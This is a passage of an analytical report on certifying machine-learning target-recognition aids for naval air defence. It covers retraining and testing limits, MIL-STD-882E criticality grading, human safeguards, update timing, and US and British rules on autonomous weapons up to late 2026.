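**Retraining** changes the aid itself. If a conventional program fails in trial 20,000, an engineer can often find the faulty line, correct it and check what else the change affects. Kroll and Berzins explain that developers cannot correct individual failures of a learned model this way. They have to retrain it, which may change its answers elsewhere, so the earlier trials no longer establish the same limit on its failure rate. If each of the monthly data updates that Cruz and colleagues recommend included retraining, testers would need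 30,000 new failure-free trials a month, or 360,000 a year, to keep supporting the claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000. Reusing the same 30,000 trials would catch some new errors, but developers would gradually adapt the aid to those trials.

Late answers are easier to limit than wrong ones. Kroll and Berzins note that engineers can guarantee a maximum response time for a system with fixed computing power if requests do not arrive faster than a stated rate and the hardware works. An enemy can exceed that rate by sending more threats at once than the designers allowed for, but the ship's software can count incoming tracks and warn the crew when the guarantee no longer applies.

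### Numbers since 2021

Researchers have since measured error rates for individual components. The drone detector DroneShield-AI, for example, missed 13 of 1,776 real radio samples. If the samples were independent, its true miss rate under the test conditions is below about 1.2 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. To estimate the risk of a drone hitting a ship, an analyst would also need to know how often other sensors detect drones that this one misses, and how often the ship destroys a drone it has detected.

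Those figures have to come from tests of whole ships and crews, and the Pentagon's testing office still lacks the data to judge even the current Aegis versions.

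## What makes the aid safer, and who decides that it is safe enough?

US safety engineers use MIL-STD-882E to grade software by how much it controls, in five categories.

| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | It controls dangerous hardware, and nobody has a chance to detect a fault and step in safely |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | It controls dangerous hardware, but independent safety mechanisms have time to step in; or it displays information that an operator must act on immediately to prevent a mishap |
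| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | It issues a command that someone else must complete, or informs critical decisions, and several independent safeguards cover each hazard |
| 4. Influential | It informs an operator's decisions, but preventing a mishap does not depend on the operator acting on it |
| 5. No safety impact | It has no part in any hazard |

Engineers combine the category with the severity of the mishap that the function could cause. This gives a criticality index from 1, the strictest, to 5.

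| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the "level of rigor", which is the set of checks the programme must carry out. Index 4 requires only safety testing. Index 3 requires deeper testing and an analysis of the requirements and architecture, index 2 adds an analysis of the design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code. A programme that leaves these checks unfinished must record the software's contribution to risk as High for index 1 or Serious for index 2.

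### Why a trained network gets stuck at the code check

One standard form of code analysis, modified condition/decision coverage, tests whether each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough for a coded rule that raises an alarm if a contact is low, closing and silent on IFF. All three conditions are true in one test, and a different condition is false in each of the other three.

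A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, with one simple check, whether a sum is above zero, repeated many times. Two tests could cover both outcomes of that check and still show almost nothing about how the aid behaves, because its behaviour depends on the network's weights. Testing every possible input is impractical. Ten measurements with 100 possible values each make 10²⁰ combinations, which would take about 3,000 years to test at a billion a second.

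Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that a programme probably could not complete the index 1 checks for a learned function whose failure could be catastrophic. They recommend giving such a function less control until new methods of analysis exist. They aim for category 3, the lowest level of control available to software that controls dangerous hardware or supplies safety-critical information where a failure could be catastrophic.

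The first step in their procedure is to ask whether the function needs machine learning at all. A function scores one point if developers build it from approximations, such as simulated data, and another if the training examples are only a sample of the cases it will have to handle. A score of one or more triggers special scrutiny. A ship's aid trained on a few thousand simulated raids would score two.

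Developers then have to explain why ordinary code could not do all or part of the job. On a ship, for example, coded rules could handle contacts that give a valid military IFF reply and leave only the others to the learned classifier. Developers must also document whether a person or conventional software can check the function. If neither can, they have to describe the method's weaknesses, justify the training data and state whether outsiders will review the data and the success rate.

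The researchers worked this out on a fictional system of two delivery robots, which follow GPS waypoints until an image-recognition network takes over to find the recipient. Delivering a package to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. The design resembles a missile that flies by waypoints until its seeker takes over. The software was still being built when the paper appeared, so the paper provides a method for safety reviews but does not measure how many accidents the method would prevent.

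### From firing to recommending

For shooting down an airliner, only the catastrophic column of the grid matters.

| What the aid does | Category | Index | Code analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fires, and nobody has time to step in | 1 | 1 | Required |
| It fires unless an independent safeguard stops it | 2 | 1 | Required |
| It recommends a target, an officer fires, and several independent safeguards cover a false identity | 3 | 2 | Not required |

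A programme therefore can't avoid the code analysis just by giving the crew a veto. Having an officer press the button isn't enough either, because category 3 also requires several independent safeguards. The programme has a weak claim to that category if the officer's only evidence is the aid's own label.

Requiring human approval can improve the aid's index much more than it improves safety. In the invented fault tree, the aid mislabels one airliner in 100, and nobody aborts the engagement in 80 per cent of those cases. In 10,000 encounters, an aid that fires by itself would therefore shoot down 80 airliners. An officer who confirms 30 per cent of the wrong labels would reduce that to 24, but one who confirms 90 per cent would reduce it only to 72. The standard gives the aid the same index with either officer. Before a navy counts human approval as a safeguard, it should measure how often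 crews stop wrong recommendations.

The same advisory aid can get a stricter grade when the hazard is a missile hitting the ship. If an officer must fire within seconds of the aid's alert, a fault or delay in the software could allow the missile to hit. That fits category 2, so the code analysis is required again. Keeping the existing coded alarm as an independent source of warning could justify a lower grade. A programme might also argue that an enemy strike is intentional and so isn't a mishap under the standard, but that would lower the grade without making anyone safer.

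Even index 2 is difficult for a trained model to meet. Nagy and Sivapragasam ask what it means to analyse the architecture or design of a network that its own developer only partly understands, but they do not answer the question. Moving to category 3 therefore removes a check that a network cannot pass, but it is still unclear what the remaining check requires.

### Finding the places where a person can step in

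If the aid is given less control, the crew needs controls of its own, and designers often forget to provide them. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, apply a method for finding what is missing. An analyst lists each task, who performs it and who could support it, then asks whether the person can observe what the software is doing, predict what it will do next and direct it to do something else. The analyst also rates how reliably each party could do the task, which reveals tasks that only the machine can do.

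The method is subjective and takes a lot of work. Nagy and Miller count 31 root causes of AI failure and at least 15 weapon functions, so there are at least 465 combinations to consider. Their example is again the delivery robots, whose display lets the user take over manually, verify the recipient by eye, cancel the delivery, abort the operation or replace the learned recognition method with a conventional one. A ship's aid would need similar controls, but the crew would have far less time to use them.

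### Six safeguards and the time they take

The safety standard ranks remedies in order of preference: eliminating the hazard through design, reducing it through design, engineered safety features, warning devices, and procedures and training. Many of Cruz and colleagues' remedies, such as annual refreshers and an updated concept of operations, belong to the last group. Most of the safeguards below rank higher.

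Time limits how many of these checks a ship can use. In the earlier example, a crew needs 15 seconds from detecting a missile to launching an interceptor. Against a missile at 300 metres per second, it could spend another 48 seconds on checks and still have time for a second shot. At 600 metres per second, it could spend only 4 seconds. At 900 metres per second, there is no time for a second shot even without checks, and 10 seconds remain before the last useful launch. The times in the table are rough estimates.

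| Safeguard | Failure it interrupts | Evidence | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent identity check | The aid labels a friend or an airliner hostile | Two operators on USS Sides took the Vincennes contact for an airliner | Under a second if automatic; perhaps 20 seconds by voice |
| Alert when an input fails | The aid or crew treats a missing IFF reply as a sign of hostility | Gettysburg's watch did not know that IFF was not working | None, if it runs before the attack |
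| Recommendation that expires | The crew acts on old advice | Timing calculations, but no published trial | None, unless the crew has to approve again |
| Rejection of unfamiliar inputs | The aid gives a confident label to an object missing from its training data | Laboratory tests, in which the classifier also got known signals wrong | Milliseconds, then however long the crew needs |
| Abort control | A mistaken shot is already in flight | The second missile at Gettysburg's returning jets left about a minute or less to act | None |
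| Fallback to coded rules | The learned part fails or meets conditions it cannot handle | Decades of coded rules in Aegis, but also Patriot's errors in 2003 | Under a second if both run together |

**An independent identity check** can also make the aid miss more attackers. Suppose two checks each label 95 per cent of hostile tracks and 2 per cent of harmless ones as hostile, and their mistakes are independent. If the aid calls a contact hostile only when both checks do, false alarms fall from 2 per cent to 0.04 per cent, but missed attackers rise from 5 per cent to almost 10 per cent. If the aid calls a contact hostile when either check does, it misses 0.25 per cent of attackers but mislabels about 4 per cent of harmless tracks.

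A captain could reasonably require the two checks to agree during a peacetime patrol but accept a warning from either one during a raid. The display should always show any disagreement, so that the crew can use the time available to resolve it. The second check should use different evidence from the first, such as a camera image or an airliner's broadcast position, so that the two don't make the same mistake.

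**Input alerts** would have been easy to provide on Gettysburg, since software could have tested the IFF equipment long before the jets returned. But a crew that gets too many alerts learns to dismiss them. Nagy and Sivapragasam also suggest that developers ask whether they can find or create enough training examples that show the effect of a corrupted data source. Developers can easily imitate dead IFF by deleting every reply from recorded tracks. An intermittent fault is harder to imitate, because real gaps may follow a pattern that random deletions would not reproduce.

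The **expiry time** of advice should depend on the incoming missile. For the 600-metre-per-second missile in the earlier example, advice to fire one interceptor, and another if the first misses, works until 19 seconds after detection. The aid should then replace it with advice to fire two together, which works until 39 seconds after detection. Replacing the advice is safer than removing it, because an officer who sees an empty screen may think the threat has gone.

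The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) provides a basis for this safeguard. It requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. A system that cannot do so must end the engagement or ask the operator for further input.

**Rejecting unfamiliar contacts** passes the hardest cases to the crew, and an enemy's new missile could produce many of them at once. If the aid rejects three contacts in a raid of 30, and each takes 20 seconds to check, the crew needs a minute. The aid should therefore keep ranking rejected contacts by their time to impact, which ordinary software can calculate from speed and course without identifying the object.

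**An abort control** is part of every operator-supervised weapon, by the directive's definition. It helps only if somebody learns of the mistake while the interceptor is still flying, and the flight may last less than 20 seconds. If only the captain can abort, a sailor who hears a friendly pilot on the radio has to explain the problem to the captain first. Letting any member of the watch abort would be faster but would make it easier to cancel a justified shot. On a peacetime patrol, the faster arrangement seems worth that risk.

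**A fallback** to coded rules needs a monitor to determine when to stop using the learned model. Suppose the aid is wrong about 1 per cent of contacts, and the rules would be wrong about 20 per cent of the contacts the aid gets wrong and 4 per cent of those it gets right. If the monitor switches to the rules for 80 per cent of the aid's mistakes and 10 per cent of its correct answers, the overall error rate falls from 1 per cent to about 0.76 per cent. If it switches for 20 per cent of the correct answers instead, the error rate rises to 1.15 per cent, which is worse than having no monitor.

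The crew also has to know which method is in use, because coded rules may rank contacts differently from the learned model. A list that suddenly changes order during an attack could confuse the crew for several seconds. Exercises should include a switch to the fallback rules, so that crews have seen one before they are in combat.

### How often should a ship receive new data?

Cruz and colleagues recommend updating data on enemy forces at least monthly. Miller and Nagy, two Navy-affiliated researchers, give almost the opposite advice for learned systems in *Using Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence (AI) System Safety*. They recommend withholding updates to training data from deployed systems for now, because nobody understands the process well enough. They want the Navy's safety authority to re-examine each update, though they accept that this is not a long-term solution.

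An aid trained on old data is unprepared for a new missile, but a retrained model can fail on a missile that the previous version handled well. The best interval between updates depends on how well the tests catch such failures. Suppose the aid's error rate rises by 0.2 percentage points for every month since the last update, because the enemy keeps changing tactics. Suppose also that some new models have a fault that testing misses, which adds 10 percentage points to the error rate until engineers find and correct it a month later.

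| Months between updates | Average added error if 1 new model in 20 has a missed fault | If 1 in 100 has one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 points | 0.20 points |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 12 | 1.24 | 1.21 |

Monthly updates are best with the stronger tests, but with the weaker tests it is better to update every two or three months. A navy that wants frequent updates should therefore first invest in fast, thorough re-testing. Waiting a year is the worst choice in both columns, which is a reason not to withhold updates for long.

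Much of the information can be kept outside the model. Ordinary software can read a file of enemy warhead sizes, kill probabilities or civil flight times, and an engineer can check each changed entry. A navy could update these files monthly or daily, and change the model's weights only after a full set of tests. The planner would still need testing across the range of values the files might contain.

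An updated model could also run beside the old one on a few ships, with its answers hidden from the crew. Engineers would compare the two models' answers and investigate each disagreement before any crew used the new model. This would test the update on real contacts without putting anyone at risk, but a quiet month at sea would provide few or no examples of an attack.

An update can also be corrupted on its way to the ship. Nagy and Miller describe a crew that downloads new training data over a poor connection. The transfer breaks off several times, and the crew misplaces the checksums, short codes that show whether a file has arrived intact. The crew believes the download is good, but nobody can predict how the weapon will behave. The ship's software could prevent this by refusing to load any file that fails an automatic check and by keeping the last approved version.

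The US Department of Defense directive requires tests to confirm that AI in weapons can be reprogrammed quickly with new data. It also requires appropriate testing of any changes made after the first operational tests, to make sure that critical safety features have not got worse. Testers must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible, but the directive sets no number of trials or maximum time. The Aegis practice of keeping the certified software and replacing only the weights file speeds up delivery, but new tests are still needed because the weights can change the system's answers even if the code stays the same.

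### Who signs for the risk?

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA) certifies weapons as safe for the US Navy. According to Nagy and Miller, it follows 882E and uses a joint software-safety guide to apply it. The Weapon System Explosives Safety Review Board, whose name dates from when explosives were the main concern, examines the evidence a weapon programme presents.

These bodies judge the safety work, but acquisition officials accept the risk that remains. Under Pentagon rules, a programme manager can accept a Medium or Low risk. A Serious risk goes to the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes, and a High risk goes to the service's head of acquisition. A representative of the weapon's future users must agree before anyone accepts a Serious or High risk.

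This arrangement gives programmes a strong incentive to describe an aid as advisory. If a programme cannot complete the index 1 checks for an aid that fires by itself, the aid's contribution to risk is High and the Navy's acquisition chief has to sign. If the programme gets the aid classed as category 3 and leaves the index 2 checks unfinished, the risk is Serious and a less senior official can sign. The lower grade is justified if the crew and the other safeguards can stop a mistake. Otherwise, the new description has moved the decision to a less senior official without much reducing the danger to an airliner.

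Nagy and Sivapragasam's table of the people involved shows why the reviewers are in a weak position. The safety engineer and the board member know that the AI matters to safety but have no established set of checks for it. The programme manager is under pressure to meet a military requirement and accepts the risk. The sailor assumes that the system is safe. The table is the researchers' view of these roles, not a survey, but it is consistent with their 2021 finding that there was no guidance on how to analyse the safety of learned functions.

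### Does an aid that recommends targets need senior approval?

Some autonomous weapons need approval from officials above the Navy. The under secretary of defense for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development begins. A second approval is required before the military can use it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

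An aid that only recommends targets does not need this senior review, because the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode. Adding an automatic mode for defending the ship would not normally trigger a review either, because the directive also exempts operator-supervised defence of crewed ships. That exemption is limited to local defence against materiel, which includes military aircraft with people aboard. The exemption extends to networked defence, so it could also apply when one ship protects another.

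If the same software, in automatic mode, selected bombers 300 kilometres away before they had fired at anything, it would be hard to call that local defence under the exemption, so the programme would probably need a senior review. The directive also forbids commanders to use a system outside the exemption without approval, so the need for approval could depend as much on a software setting chosen at sea as on the original design.

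An exempt programme still needs a legal review, and before formal development and again before use it has to document why it is exempt. But no official outside the normal acquisition process has to ask whether the crew can exercise judgement in the 10 seconds available.

An advisory aid might fall outside the directive, which covers only weapon systems. A program such as Iris, which runs on top of a ship's existing systems, could count either as part of the weapon or as separate decision software. CSIS argues that the whole chain of software from detection to engagement should count as a weapon system. That definition would cover an aid whose label determines what an automatic weapon engages. It could also cover so much software that reviewers would have little time for the most dangerous functions, unless the rules continued to exempt some of it.

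A statement quoted by Breaking Defense indicated that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to undergo the review. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review, which the deputy secretary of defense can do for urgent military need. Congress has since shown more interest in such waivers. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* describes a provision in the act on notification of waivers under the directive.

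### How Britain differs

Britain's main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They apply to AI across defence, whether or not it is part of an autonomous weapon, so they cover an aid that only recommends targets. In the United States, by contrast, whether such an aid needs a senior review depends on its role in the engagement.

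JSP 936 also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and how senior the approver must be depends on the assessed risk. An advisory aid that could cause the loss of an airliner should therefore get high-level attention in Britain, even though a person fires the weapon. That is an advantage over the American exemption, provided the assessors recognise how much the crew will rely on the advice.

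Britain also handles safety evidence differently. A British project makes a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. This approach doesn't require a code analysis that a neural network cannot meaningfully pass. But it relies more on reviewers to notice when a well-written argument rests on simulations that do not resemble combat. Neither approach determines how many failure-free trials are enough.

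### The rules in late 2026

The US military standard for system safety is still MIL-STD-882E, and Document Center's *MIL-STD-882 System Safety* lists the version with the September 2023 change as current. A presentation published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, describes the slow process for replacing it with 882F. Expert subgroups look for gaps, the chairs combine their findings, and a working group from across the armed services comments before anyone submits a draft.

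According to DeLuca, the plan in 2024 was to make some of the changes in 882F and others in 882G. Splitting the work could bring AI guidance into use sooner if it is in 882F, but could delay it by years if it is in 882G. In the meantime, each programme has to work out with its reviewers what an analysis of a learned function's design should include.

More guidance is available on testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) states that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Small changes in input can alter a model's output, and frequent changes to the system make it hard to generalise from earlier tests. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start of development, writing requirements that they can test, and designing the aid together with the plan for using it.

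It also recommends formal methods, which use mathematics to prove a property for a whole range of inputs instead of trying them one by one. Suppose a very simple classifier gives "airliner" a score 1.5 higher than "hostile". Errors in three measurements change that gap by up to 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 for every unit of error. If each measurement is wrong by at most *δ*, the gap can shrink by at most:

(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) × *δ* = 1.6*δ*

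The label therefore cannot change while *δ* is below 1.5 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.94. For a neural network, a program has to calculate such limits layer by layer, and they often become too wide to prove anything useful. This kind of proof also shows only that the label is stable, so if the classifier had wrongly called the airliner hostile by the same margin, the proof would have held for that label too.

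Formal methods could still provide part of the new analysis that Nagy and Sivapragasam hoped for. For example, a navy might prove that losing an IFF reply can never by itself change a contact from "unknown" to "hostile". That guarantee would be valuable in a case like Gettysburg, and proving it requires no assumption about how often IFF fails.

Following the guidebook is not a condition of approval. It leaves more detail on safety engineering and a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to later editions, although these subjects matter most for a machine-learning weapons planner. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, lists no later AI test guide in its entries up to April 2026.

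Directive 3000.09 is scheduled to change faster than the safety standard. The June memorandum's 90-day deadline for an update passed on 3 September 2026, but there appears to be no public replacement for the 2023 text. The memorandum also orders an annual review, which CSIS notes puts the directive on a fixed cycle for the first time. Yearly revisions could keep definitions up to date, but a programme that takes five years to develop might have to satisfy several versions.

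People outside the Pentagon disagree about what the update should do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for a more limited update to the definitions. The US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and mentioned targeting recommendations. He questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis, given the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". He was right to mention recommendations, because an advisory aid can contribute to a friendly-fire accident without needing a senior review.

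Suppliers have also tried to set limits. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after it refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for domestic mass surveillance. The dispute concerned general-purpose AI models, not a ship's radar classifier, but it shows that a supplier's contract is an uncertain safeguard if the military customer objects to it.

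Some of the organisations involved in these decisions are also new. In autumn 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, and the Pentagon had already created a joint task force to coordinate defences against drones. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo dated 5 November in which Hegseth tells senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone systems as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. He adds that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones.

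Counting the risk of inaction is sensible, because a ship without a working defence can lose its crew. But an official who knows that every refusal will be reported has a reason to approve a doubtful system. To offset this, the Pentagon could require an equally prominent record of the risk of action, including the aid's measured error rate on friendly and civilian aircraft and the checks the programme left unfinished. The memo concerns counter-drone systems, so it would not necessarily apply to an aid for all of Aegis. It could apply to an aid introduced for defence against drones and later extended to missiles and aircraft, and reviewers would then have to insist on new tests for the wider role.
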